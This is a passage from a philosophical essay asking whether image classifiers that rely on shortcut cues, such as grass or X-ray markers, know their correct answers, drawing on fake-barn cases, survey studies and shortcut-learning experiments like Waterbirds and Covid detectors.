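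So both accounts can support criticism of the hospital that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders, though for different reasons. They differ when little is at stake. Suppose someone uses the model that relies on water to tell gulls from warblers, just for fun, on a coast where it is nearly always right. Smart and colleagues would have no reason to object, but Vandenburgh would still say that the user doesn't know the bird is a gull. It's hard to see how a moral complaint could explain that lack of knowledge.

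## Whether luck in the surroundings destroys knowledge at all

Goldman and Pritchard both hold that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, and the fake-barn reading of shortcuts depends on that verdict. If Henry does know, a classifier in his position may know too. It could have been shown a camel on a lawn and misclassified it, but that possibility would not count against the correct answer it gave.

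Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, lists Robert Brandom and William Lycan among several others who agree with Sosa that Henry knows. They argue that he knows because his eyesight is working properly and his belief comes from it.

Guindon (2025) points out in *Luck and normative achievements* that the usual argument for denying Henry knowledge is circular. Defenders of safety say Henry doesn't know because his belief could easily have been false. When asked why knowledge should require more than a true belief that comes from ability, they answer that otherwise Henry would know. This doesn't defeat the argument, since philosophers often use a case to support a principle and the principle to explain the case. But it means that the verdict on Henry has to be convincing by itself.

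### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. He counts an apt belief as a basic kind of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

Sosa's own example resembles the barn case. A woman looks at a red surface in white light and believes that it is red. A hidden joker controls both the surface and the lamp, and could just as easily have shown her a white surface in red light, which would have looked the same. Sosa thinks her belief is apt, because she got the colour right through good colour vision in good light, so she has animal knowledge. But she lacks reflective knowledge, because she is right only by luck that the conditions suit her eyesight. By the same reasoning, Henry has animal knowledge of the barn but not reflective knowledge.

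This explains both reactions to Henry, that he sees the barn perfectly well and that he is still in a worse position than an ordinary driver. Paulson doubts that we can separate the two kinds of knowledge in adults. That doubt matters less for a simple classifier, which produces an output without assessing whether the conditions suit it. If such a classifier has any knowledge, it is animal knowledge. A confidence score wouldn't add the second level if it also depended on the grass, because it would be just as high for a camel on a lawn.

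### How the verdict changes with the details

In *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, Gendler and Hawthorne (2005) catalogue variations on Goldman's story. They suggest that the concept of knowledge, before philosophers shaped it, may never have consistently excluded even the original case. A few variations, the first two invented here, show the problem.

Suppose all the façades are on the far side of a river that has no bridge, and Henry's road stays on the near side. He presumably knows that he sees a barn. Now suppose there is a bridge a mile ahead and Henry has not decided whether to cross it. He could quite easily come across a façade, but it would be odd if opening the bridge had deprived him of knowledge about the barn in front of him.

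In the second variation, the façades were due to go up yesterday, but the lorry carrying them had a flat tyre and they never went up. Henry drives past the one real barn today. He could very easily have been surrounded by façades and have looked at one of them. Even so, many people would say he knows that he is seeing a barn, since everything in sight that looks like a barn is one.

Jennifer Lackey's example, which Paulson retells, supports the opposite conclusion. A farming town has filled a field with façades but always keeps its one real barn at the southern end. Janice grew up in a house on that spot. She can take her eyes off the road only briefly, and she is so attached to her old home that she would never have looked anywhere else. Her belief that she sees a barn is therefore safe, but Lackey and Paulson think she doesn't know it.

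Anyone who accepts these last two verdicts will have trouble explaining them by safety. Henry seems to know when the lorry breaks down even though his belief is unsafe, and Janice seems not to know even though hers is safe. Real façades stand near Janice, but none stand near Henry when the lorry breaks down. So people may deny that Henry knows in the original story because fakes surround him, and not because he could easily have been wrong. Pritchard's explanation of the barn case would then be mistaken even if his verdict is correct.

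### What people say when asked

In *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether the general public shares the usual verdict. Participants were less inclined to grant knowledge in fake-barn cases than in ordinary ones, but they still granted it. Older participants were less likely to grant it than younger ones. Adding more fakes made no difference.

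The result about the number of fakes poses a difficulty for the fake-barn reading. The home distribution and the zoo differ only in how many camels stand on grass, and the reading relies on that difference to explain why an answer could be knowledge at home but not at the zoo. If people judge a district with a few façades no differently from one with many, their judgments don't support the claim that knowledge is lost above some rate of error.

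In *Knowledge and Luck*, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015) compared several kinds of luck in four online experiments with US residents. In the first, 135 people each read one version of a story about Darrel, an ecologist. Through his binoculars, Darrel sees an animal with red markings, and he notes that there is at least one red speckled ground squirrel in that zone of the park. They then chose whether Darrel "knows" this or "only believes" it.

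- When the animal was a squirrel and there were no lookalikes, 81% said he knows.
- When it was a squirrel but prairie dogs with the same markings had invaded, 67% said so.
- When it was one of the prairie dogs, 16% did.

The difference between 81% and 67% was not statistically significant, and Turri and colleagues conclude that a failed threat is compatible with knowledge. But with about 45 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The cases also differ in that Darrel's claim was about the zone, while Henry's is about the building in front of him. The story with the prairie dogs mentions squirrels in the zone, so Darrel might well have been right even if he had looked at the wrong animal. For the same reason, the third version resembles the hidden sheep case, though Turri and colleagues meant it as a plain case of ignorance.

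The last experiment had 813 participants and seven kinds of story about Emma, who buys a stone from a diamond display and puts it in her pocket. The question was whether she knows, as she leaves the shop, that there is a diamond in her pocket.

| The stone she bought | What happened next | Said she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Nothing | 90% |
| Diamond | A thief tried to steal it and failed | 83% |
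| Diamond | A thief stole it, and someone slipped another diamond into her pocket | 55% |
| Diamond | A thief stole it, but her grandmother had long ago sewn a diamond into the pocket | 39% |
| Fake | A thief stole it, and someone slipped a diamond into her pocket | 38% |
| Fake | A thief stole it, but her grandmother had long ago sewn a diamond into the pocket | 19% |
| Fake | Nothing | 12% |

The difference between 90% and 83% was again not significant, although it went in the same direction as before. Taken together with the finding of Colaço and colleagues, this suggests that luck in the surroundings makes people slightly less willing to grant knowledge. Luck that changes what makes the belief true has a much larger effect. (The thief threatens the diamond itself, not Emma's ability to recognise one, so the prairie dogs are the closer match to Henry's façades.)

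The middle figures are less stable than the others. In the second experiment, the squirrel Darrel had seen left the zone while another moved in, and 66% of participants said he knew there was a squirrel there. In the third, which had 576 participants, the figure for an almost identical story was 54%.

By some philosophers' definitions, five of the seven stories about Emma are Gettier cases, and the share of people who granted her knowledge in those five ranged from 19% to 83%. Turri and colleagues therefore call "Gettier case" a "theoretically useless" category. This is a good reason to ask more than whether a shortcut's right answers are Gettier cases. It also matters in these stories whether Emma ever detected the thing her belief is about. The grass rule never detects the cow, which puts it nearer the bottom of the table, but none of the stories quite matches it, because the rule doesn't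 mistake a lookalike for a cow, at least not in an ordinary pasture.

In a later survey with another story modelled on the barn case, both laypeople and expert epistemologists also tended to grant knowledge. The laypeople may have done so because many of them judge knowledge from the believer's own point of view. This can't fully explain the answers about Darrel, however. A squirrel and a prairie dog look the same to him, yet 67% of participants granted him knowledge in one case and 16% in the other.

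Surveys like these can show that a verdict is not obvious to everyone, which is a problem for an argument that starts by calling it obvious, but they cannot establish whether Henry knows. Turri and colleagues quote J. L. Austin's remark that ordinary language is the first word but not the last. Paulson adds that people long took jadeite and nephrite for a single mineral, until specialists found that they were two. The effect of age also raises the question of whose judgments should count. Philosophers still dispute how far such differences between groups go. Stich (2013), in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, argues that Jennifer Nagel's theoretical argument on the question rests on a misleading account of the scientific literature.

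Participants had to choose between "knows" and "only believes", which also limits what can be concluded from their answers. If 55% choose "knows", about half of the participants may be sure that Emma knows and the rest sure that she doesn't, or nearly all of them may think the case is borderline.

### Knowledge by degrees

Paulson thinks some cases really are in between. Suppose a professor counts 50 students and concludes that her 60 handouts are enough, but she has miscounted and there are 51. Her belief is true, but it rests on a falsehood, so its truth is slightly accidental. Paulson calls this coach-class knowledge, after the cheaper seats on an aeroplane. First-class knowledge involves no accident, and a classic Gettier case involves too much to count as either class.

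He puts Henry's kind of case in coach class. His argument uses the idea of a *defeater*, here a fact that would undermine a person's reasons if she learned it. The presence of the façades is a defeater for the driver, because she assumes that conditions are normal. But appearances are not misleading at the spot where she is looking, and somebody who knew both facts could trust her eyes again.

Paulson contrasts her with a teacher whose student, Mr Nogot, claims to own a Ferrari and drives one to campus. The teacher concludes that someone in the class owns a Ferrari. Nogot is lying, and the conclusion is true only because he borrowed the car from a classmate who owns it. No further fact would make Nogot's word good evidence again, so the teacher has neither kind of knowledge.

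One might object that the further fact replaces the driver's evidence instead of restoring it. If someone told her that this was the only real barn in the county, she would know it was a barn without looking. Paulson can avoid this objection by describing the fact more carefully, as "Nothing at this spot is a façade". The driver could know that without knowing that there is a barn there, so she would still have to look.

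Another objection is that knowledge may simply require a belief to be non-accidental enough, just as it requires enough justification. Everything above the threshold would then be knowledge, with no classes within it. Paulson answers that two categories would force us to group Henry either with the victims of Gettier cases or with ordinary drivers, and Henry differs from both. This is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't settle what a person may do with coach-class knowledge, which Paulson says is often good enough for practical purposes. Vandenburgh holds that we should trust a model only if we can know its outputs are correct, so he would have to say which class of knowledge he means.

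Paulson doesn't discuss classifiers, but his test gives different results for two of the shortcuts discussed earlier. Suppose the user of the cow classifier wrongly assumes it responds to the animal. Learning about the grass would defeat her reason for believing the output. If she also learned that nearly every animal on grass in this collection is a cow, she would regain some reason to believe the output "cow", since it is still evidence that the photograph shows a pasture. No similar fact would help the doctor at the city hospital, because every scan there carries the metal token. Once she learns about it, the output "pneumonia" gives her no evidence beyond the hospital's 80% rate.

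### The dog and the red walls

Guindon argues that knowledge can survive a risk of error, because other achievements do. In one of his examples, Danny sees smoke pouring from her duplex and runs in to rescue her foster dog. The elderly couple next door rarely go out, but today they happen to be away. If they had been home, Danny would still have gone for the dog, and that would have been wrong. Guindon thinks she deserves credit for what she did, even though she could easily have acted wrongly.

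He argues similarly that a belief can be well founded on good reasons even if those reasons could easily have been inadequate. In both cases the person is lucky to be in a world where the performance succeeds, which he calls modal luck. Unless there is a special reason to treat knowledge differently, we should expect it to be compatible with modal luck too.

Guindon also gives a direct example, in which Efe plans to paint her gallery's red walls white and then light them red for Fahim's birthday party. The shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls as they are and the red lamps off. Fahim arrives and sees that the walls are red. Guindon takes it to be obvious that Fahim knows this. But if the shop had sold Efe the right paint, Fahim would have falsely believed that the walls were red.

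A defender of safety could reply that knowledge differs from Danny's rescue. We rely on people who know things to tell us about cases other than the one in front of them, but nobody needs the rescue to be repeatable. Some readers may also give Danny less credit once they learn what she would have done to her neighbours.

Even if Guindon is right about Fahim, it doesn't follow that Henry knows. Guindon points out that the façades really stand in Henry's district, whereas the white paint belongs to a party that nearly happened but didn't. He leaves open whether this difference matters, though he would be content if Henry did know. If it does matter, a zoo may stop the answer "cow" from being knowledge by moving its camels onto the lawn, but not by nearly moving them.

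### Carter's golfer

Pritchard needs a separate condition against luck because he thinks Henry's true belief is an achievement but not knowledge. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that the belief isn't an achievement in the relevant sense, so the ability condition alone can exclude it from knowledge.

Carter distinguishes two things we might credit to Henry's ability. One is that Henry has a true belief, and the other is that the belief he has is true. Luck in the first is harmless, like the bank teller's luck in glimpsing the robber's face. Only luck in the second threatens knowledge. Carter thinks it would be odd if knowledge required one of these to be free of luck and the other to come from ability, so he applies both requirements to the second.

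He then proposes a test on which a success is not primarily due to someone's ability if, with the same exercise of ability, they would have failed in most nearby possibilities. For example, suppose a skilled golfer hits a ball into the hole from 300 yards. His skill explains why the ball went towards the flag, but not why it went in, since most equally good shots would have missed. Carter says the same about Archie, who would have hit a forcefield with most shots of equal skill, and about Henry, who would have been wrong about most of the buildings around him.

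The golfer seems a poor guide to the other two cases. Nobody can reliably hole a ball from 300 yards, even in perfect conditions, whereas Archie can reliably hit an ordinary target and Henry can reliably recognise a barn. The test's result also depends on whether we keep the target the same. If Archie aims at the same target again, he will nearly always hit it. He fails in most nearby possibilities only if we let him pick a different target, and someone who sides with Sosa has no reason to allow that.

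Carter's test also gives little reason to deny the grass rule credit. If we count nearby possibilities by the mix of photographs, the test rules out credit where "cow" is right one time in five, but not where it is right half the time, let alone at home, where it is right 95% of the time. Passing the test doesn't show that the rule deserves credit, though, because Carter offers the test only to show when credit is not due.

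### Competence at recognising what?

If Sosa is right about Henry, the same reasoning applies most clearly to the detector that confuses SARS with Covid. If the detector responds to the damage Covid does to the lungs, a correct diagnosis comes from its ability to read scans, and the SARS patients in the next beds are like the barn façades around Henry. On Sosa's view, the diagnosis can be animal knowledge, although Vandenburgh counts it as unsafe.

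The answer also depends on how we describe the ability. In *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, García Rodríguez (2018) argues that the barn story is ambiguous about which visual ability the driver, Henry, has or lacks, and that once we resolve the ambiguity, he has limited knowledge. Henry can tell barns from silos, for instance, but not from façades, just as the detector can tell Covid from health but not from SARS.

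Sosa requires that competence explain why a belief is correct, not merely why the person holds it. If a classifier labels images "cow" by recognising grass, that ability explains why it gives the output. It explains why the output is correct only if recognising grass is also a way of being competent at recognising cows.

The most generous argument that the grass rule is a competence starts from the fact that every competence needs suitable conditions. Henry's eyesight needs light and a clear view. Perhaps the grass rule is a competence at recognising cows that needs pastures with hardly any camels. Its right answers at home could then be apt. But at the zoo, camels stand on the lawns, so the conditions are unsuitable and even a right answer would not be apt. Henry still has light and a clear view among the façades. Sosa's view would therefore grant knowledge to Henry in his district but not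 to the classifier at the zoo, even though the zoo is where the classifier most resembles Henry.

Someone could object that Henry's competence also depends on the district having no façades. That would put him back in the same position as the classifier, but his belief would then not be apt, and Sosa would lose his reason for saying that Henry knows.

If recognising grass is not a competence at recognising cows, then on Sosa's view the grass rule doesn't produce knowledge, even in a country without camels. A classifier that responds sometimes to a black-and-white hide and sometimes to grass is harder to judge. When it correctly labels a Friesian in a meadow, we can't tell whether it meets Sosa's condition until we find out which of the two features produced the label.

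## What the classifier responds to: the target, the cue or both

Much of the dispute about a right answer depends on what produced it. If the output "cow" depends on the cow, the classifier is in something like Henry's position, and only its surroundings can keep the answer from being knowledge. If the output depends on the grass alone, the comparisons with the farmer and the Blue Bus case become stronger, and so does the complaint that the classifier isn't competent at recognising cows. The grass rule ignores the animal by stipulation, but researchers have to find out by experiment what a real network responds to.

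### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to be able to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right if the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong otherwise. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people made a tiny, unintended head movement when Hans reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw it. Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among the older names for shortcut learning.

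Pfungst removed the cue without changing the sum, and the opposite experiment would be to change the target while keeping the cue. For example, a questioner who wrongly believes that 3 + 4 is 8 would presumably move at the eighth tap, and Hans would stop there.

Yet Hans's right answers are better connected to the truth than the grass rule's. If a competent questioner asks a different sum, she expects a different number and moves at a different tap, so Hans's answer changes too. Replacing the cow doesn't change the grass, so the grass rule's answer stays the same. An onlooker could learn the answer to the sum from Hans's tapping, roughly as one learns the temperature from a thermometer, even though Hans can't add. So even when an answer depends only on a cue, it matters whether the cue depends on the target.

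### Changing one thing at a time

Vandenburgh's test, which swaps the gull over water for a warbler, also keeps the cue and changes the target. The result can depend on what replaces the target. Henry's belief would survive if a façade replaced the barn, but not if a silo did. Likewise, a classifier that responded only to the animal might label a bison a cow because the two look alike, so this error wouldn't show that it had ignored the animal. Getting the same output with a bison, a tractor and nothing at all would be much stronger evidence that it had. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may label a lush, hilly landscape a "herd of grazing sheep" although it contains no animal.

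We can also keep the target and change the cue, as Pfungst did. If the output changes, the cue made a difference, but the target may have too. A network might output "cow" only when it detects both a cow's shape and grass, so changing either one changes the answer. We therefore have to vary both the target and the cue to find out what an answer depends on.

### Swapped markers on chest X-rays

Vandenburgh took his Covid detector from DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks in the same way as several recently published Covid detectors. In their first dataset, the 408 scans with Covid came from one collection and the 112,120 without it came from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new scans from the same collections but lost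 half their performance on scans from other hospitals.

X-rays carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues then took one scan with Covid and one without and swapped their markers by hand, leaving the lungs unchanged.

They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Covid to the probability of no Covid. The log odds rose by 13.85 for the scan without Covid and fell by 5.63 for the scan with Covid. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against Covid into 1,000 to 1 in favour. In another scan without Covid, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in the Covid collection. That raised the log odds by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700.

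Any change to a scan might affect the output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers. Judging by their significance figures, none of these swaps lowered the output for the Covid scan as much as swapping the markers did, and only about four raised the output for the other scan by more.

These are large effects, but the figures for the markers come from a single pair of scans. They also show only that the cue mattered, so the detectors may have used the lungs too. In maps of the pixels that most influenced the output, the lungs sometimes stood out, along with markers, image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a program to make scans without Covid look like scans with it, and the reverse. The program changed how opaque the lungs looked, but it also changed the markers and the edges. The detectors reliably switched their answers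 on these scans, but we can't tell which change was responsible.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of Covid. They add that some cues, such as the patient's sex, could also help the networks at new hospitals, so good results there wouldn't prove that a network had relied on the lungs.

However, their conclusion is about performance over many patients. If a network responds to the lungs in some patients and to the marker in others, a doctor can't tell from the average which of the two produced a particular diagnosis.

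Better data can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that were each built to detect one shortcut. These classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the Covid and non-Covid scans in a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other kinds of cues.

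### Objects on other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied image backgrounds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted some of the photographs into nine classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

Cutting and pasting leaves traces that could themselves cause a network to make errors. To allow for this, Xiao and colleagues compared two sets of pasted images. In one, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, so a dog might get the background from a photograph of another dog. In the other, it came from a random class. One network classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of the images with a background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a random background. So pasting lowered its accuracy by about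 14 percentage points, and switching from a same-class background to a random one lowered it by another 6.

This second loss ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes. But all of these networks still classified between 54% and 78% of the images with random backgrounds correctly. A rule that used only the background would have classified one in nine correctly, or 11%. So these networks used the background, but relied on it far less than the grass rule does.

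Xiao and colleagues also ran a test similar to Vandenburgh's replacement test. They pasted other objects onto the backgrounds of insect photographs. On the most misleading background, a network output "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects, though most backgrounds misled it much less often. So if the network correctly outputs "insect" for the original photograph with that background, that answer is much more likely to fail the replacement test than its answers for most other insects.

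For 87.5% of the objects, they found some background that made the network output the background's class. This is their most striking figure, but it is less worrying than it sounds, because it doesn't measure how often anyone would come across such a background. Goldman's question about a façade in Sweden applies here too.

They also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs correctly. They counted a photograph if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. The estimate may be too high, because the pasting itself could have caused some of those failures.

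### Waterbirds on land

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds, a dataset that resembles the simplified example of cows and camels. They cut birds out of photographs and labelled each one a waterbird or a landbird. In the training data, they put 95% of the waterbirds on a background of water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. Researchers still use Waterbirds to test for shortcuts.

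A network trained in the standard way averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images in the home mix, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it was right only 60.0% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. If that combination was waterbirds on land, as in a later replication, the average barely reflects these errors because such images make up only about 1.2% of the home mix. Getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

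Another network, whose training stopped after one pass through the data, still averaged 93.8% accuracy but was right only 6.7% of the time in the worst group. On those images it behaved almost exactly like the grass rule. So two networks whose average scores differ by 3.5 points can depend on the bird to very different degrees.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, give the accuracy of a standard network for all four combinations:

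| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.6% | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds | 72.9% | 96.5% |

Each column has one kind of background and different birds. A rule based only on the background would get every landbird on land right and every waterbird on land wrong, while one based only on the bird would do about equally well on both backgrounds. This network followed neither rule. It still recognised 72.9% of the waterbirds on land, but labelled the other 27.1% landbirds.

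Vandenburgh describes a test that gives a yes or no for one picture at a time, but figures like these are proportions. If the classifier would also have output "landbird" for about a quarter of waterbirds, it's not obvious whether its correct output for the landbird in the picture counts as safe. Vandenburgh's threshold π raised the same difficulty.

### A network that encodes the bird

A network that misclassifies conflict cases may still contain the information needed to classify them correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found this on the Waterbirds dataset in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

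These networks process an image through a series of layers that turn it into a long list of numbers called features. For each label, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Some features may carry information about the bird and others about the background. If the weights on the background features are large, the background can decide the output even though other features carry good information about the bird.

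Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group:

| Training images in which bird and background matched | Ordinary images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
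| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The training images for the network in the bottom row included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and the network did very badly on those combinations. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on images where the background was no help in classifying them.

They next kept the network's features but replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy in the home mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been useful there. A reliabilist who considers only accuracy in the home mix must therefore say that the original network's answers are better justified, although the new network's answers depend more on the bird.

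One reason for caution is that the networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may already have had some ability to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining on ImageNet. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the target, something harder to classify such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the target in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got every image wrong in the worst group of conflict cases. A simple classifier trained on the networks' features could still recover the target well in two of the three versions, but did much less well in the hardest, where the target was a car or a truck.

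Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network sometimes discards important information about the target before the last layer. They improved results in the worst-performing groups by retraining on features from all the layers.

### Does an unused competence count?

Suppose a network correctly labels a waterbird on water because of the background alone, even though its features contain enough information to recognise the bird. Because the network did not use that information, it may not deserve the credit we give Henry for his ability to recognise barns.

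The ability condition doesn't allow this, because a competence that had no influence on a belief can't explain why it is true. If a radiologist who can read a scan is tired and goes by the hospital's metal token instead, her skill at reading scans doesn't explain why she is right when she is. Reliabilism gives the same result, since it assesses the process that produced the belief, not a better one that was available.

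The success of last-layer retraining is also fairly weak evidence of the original classifier's ability. Retraining uses new labelled examples to build a classifier that gives different answers. Its success shows that the information was available in the earlier layers, but the original classifier may have answered correctly without using it.

The experiment with grey backgrounds is better evidence, because the network recognised the birds with its original weights as soon as the background was gone. A defender of the fake-barn reading can say that the network already had the ability and the background kept the network from using it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it won't break when you drop it. But in the setting where we want to credit the network with knowledge, every bird has a background, so the network would never recognise a bird there by the bird alone.

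The defender can argue more convincingly that the bird's features also contribute to the output in ordinary images. When a waterbird is on water, the bird and the background both raise the score for "waterbird", and either may be enough on its own. If two people push a stalled car that either could have moved alone, we don't say that neither of them moved it. The bird's contribution might then satisfy the weak ability condition, which requires only that being right be a product of ability. Whether it satisfies the strong condition is less clear.

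It may not even be possible to divide credit for a correct classification between separate features. Le and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to images of skin lesions in which some of the healthy patients, but none of those with cancer, wore coloured patches. Some units in the network responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so whether these units count as recognising lesions depends on what else is in the image. The retrained network still relied on some of them.

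### A rule that uses the cue and is never wrong

An answer can be safe even if the cue contributes to it. Vandenburgh shows this with a simple rule. Let x be 1 if the target is present and 0 if it is absent, and define y the same way for the cue. The rule calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs "present" if z is more than 0.5.

| Target (x) | Cue (y) | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | absent |
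| 0 | 1 | 0 | absent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | present |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | present |

The cue raises z from 1 to 1.3 when the target is present, so a method for explaining the output could reasonably list the cue as an influence. But the output is always right. If we remove the target and keep the cue, z falls from 1.3 to 0 and the output correctly changes to "absent". Vandenburgh concludes that an explanation highlighting an irrelevant feature is evidence, but not proof, that something is wrong.

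The rule is unusually harmless because the cue counts only when the target is present. In a note, Kirichenko and colleagues report that the scores on Waterbirds are close to a sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. A simple version is z = x + wy, where w is the weight of the cue. If w is 0.3, the cue alone gives z = 0.3, and the output is always right. If w is 0.6, the cue alone gives z = 0.6, and the output is wrong whenever the cue appears without the target. Both rules use the cue in every image that contains it, but only the second gives unsafe answers.

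Evidence of the target also usually comes in degrees. Suppose the bird is blurred, so that x is 0.4. Vandenburgh's rule then gives 0.4 without the cue and 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 with it, and the cue decides the output. If another kind of bird would also give an x of 0.4 in a blurred picture, the rule would give the same output for that bird. An answer about a blurred picture could then be unsafe even though the same rule gives safe answers for clear pictures.

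Using the cue can still be reasonable. The birdwatcher who combined habitat with plumage did much the same, and Xiao and colleagues point out that people may need the background when an object is blurry or distorted. Using the cue becomes a problem when it outweighs clear evidence of the target.

The skin images may be a real case in which a cue influences a network without deciding its answers. The network had seen coloured patches only on healthy patients, so if it had relied on them alone, it would have labelled every lesion with a patch harmless. Le and colleagues added patches to images of cancerous lesions to test this combination. The original network correctly recognised 65.0% of the cancerous lesions with a patch and 64.4% of those without. On these figures, the patches hardly affected its answers about cancer at all, although maps of the network's activity highlighted patches in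 images of healthy patients. (The added patches may have looked different to the network from the real ones.)

### Whether better models still do this

Many of these experiments used fairly old networks. Xiao and colleagues had already found in 2020 that networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to lose less accuracy when the background no longer matched the object. But those networks were also better at guessing the class from the background alone, so progress made networks better at using both the target and the cue. Geirhos and colleagues warn that collecting more data doesn't by itself remove shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases of their own.

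Language models can also rely on cues. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, contradictions often contained negation words such as "never" or "nobody". When the examples were grouped by correct label and whether they contained such a word, BERT was right 82.5% of the time on average but only 65.7% in its worst group. BERT is tiny compared with today's language models, so this result is weak evidence of how much they rely on such words.

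In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps and put other objects in their place. They could then compare, for example, a bird in a scene that had contained a similar bird with a television in the same scene.

All 35 models became less accurate as the new object became less like the original one. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most dissimilar objects than for the most similar ones. CLIP showed the same pattern, so training on text hadn't removed its dependence on backgrounds. But CLIP dates from 2021, and much larger models that handle both text and images might do better.

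As with Xiao and colleagues' networks, the object mattered more than its background. Placing objects on plain or random backgrounds lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When shown only the background, six of the models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. That is far above chance, since ImageNet has 1,000 categories, but far below their accuracy with the object in view.

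The decline also depends on how one measures similarity. Bersch and colleagues counted two categories as similar if ten image classifiers represented them similarly. When they instead measured similarity by how word meanings are related, the results followed a different pattern. A mismatch usually made recognition harder, but in some scenes accuracy rose as the object became less similar. This happened more often in human surroundings than in natural ones. So models don't always do worse when a combination looks stranger to us.

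Bersch and colleagues also looked for unused competence in one of the models, a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and combines information from them to reach an answer. They examined which category each patch indicated by itself. In some of the images that the network got wrong, many patches indicated the correct object. By taking the patches into account when ranking the possible answers, they raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though they measured this on the same images they had used to develop the method.

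These cases resemble the network that encoded the bird but classified the image by its background, but they became only modestly more common as objects and backgrounds grew less alike. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images in which few patches indicated the correct object, so the network had no correct identification for the background to outweigh.

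## Which surroundings count, and how to describe the method

Even a complete account of what a network responds to would not settle whether its right answers are knowledge. The example stipulates exactly what the grass rule responds to, and people can still disagree about how reliable the rule is. Their answer depends on how they describe the rule's method and which other photographs they consider. Much of the disagreement between the fake-barn reading and its rivals comes from these two choices.

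### One answer, many methods

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman, Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, because a type can happen again, and what happened in Smith belongs to endlessly many types. She formed a belief by sight. She also judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable than sight in general, and judged the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a window), which is usually unreliable. The *generality problem* is that reliabilism can't be used to evaluate her belief until somebody says which type matters.

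The cow classifier has the same problem. Suppose it labels 1,000 photographs from its home distribution and another 1,000 from a zoo, half of them cows and half camels, all on lawns. It gets 950 right at home and 500 at the zoo. Now take one photograph from home that shows a cow on grass, which the classifier labels "cow". Each of these is a true description of what it did:

| Description | Photographs it covers | Share right |
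|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs from the home distribution | 1,000 | 95% |
| Telling cows from camels | 2,000 | 72.5% |
| Answering "cow" because there is grass | 1,500 | 65% |
| Labelling a photograph of a cow | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| Labelling a photograph of a cow on grass | 975 | 100% |

A defender of the answer will choose the first description, and a critic will choose the third. The last two are true but useless. A rule that called every animal a cow would be right about every photograph of a cow, and a description that mentions both the cow and the grass already contains the correct answer.

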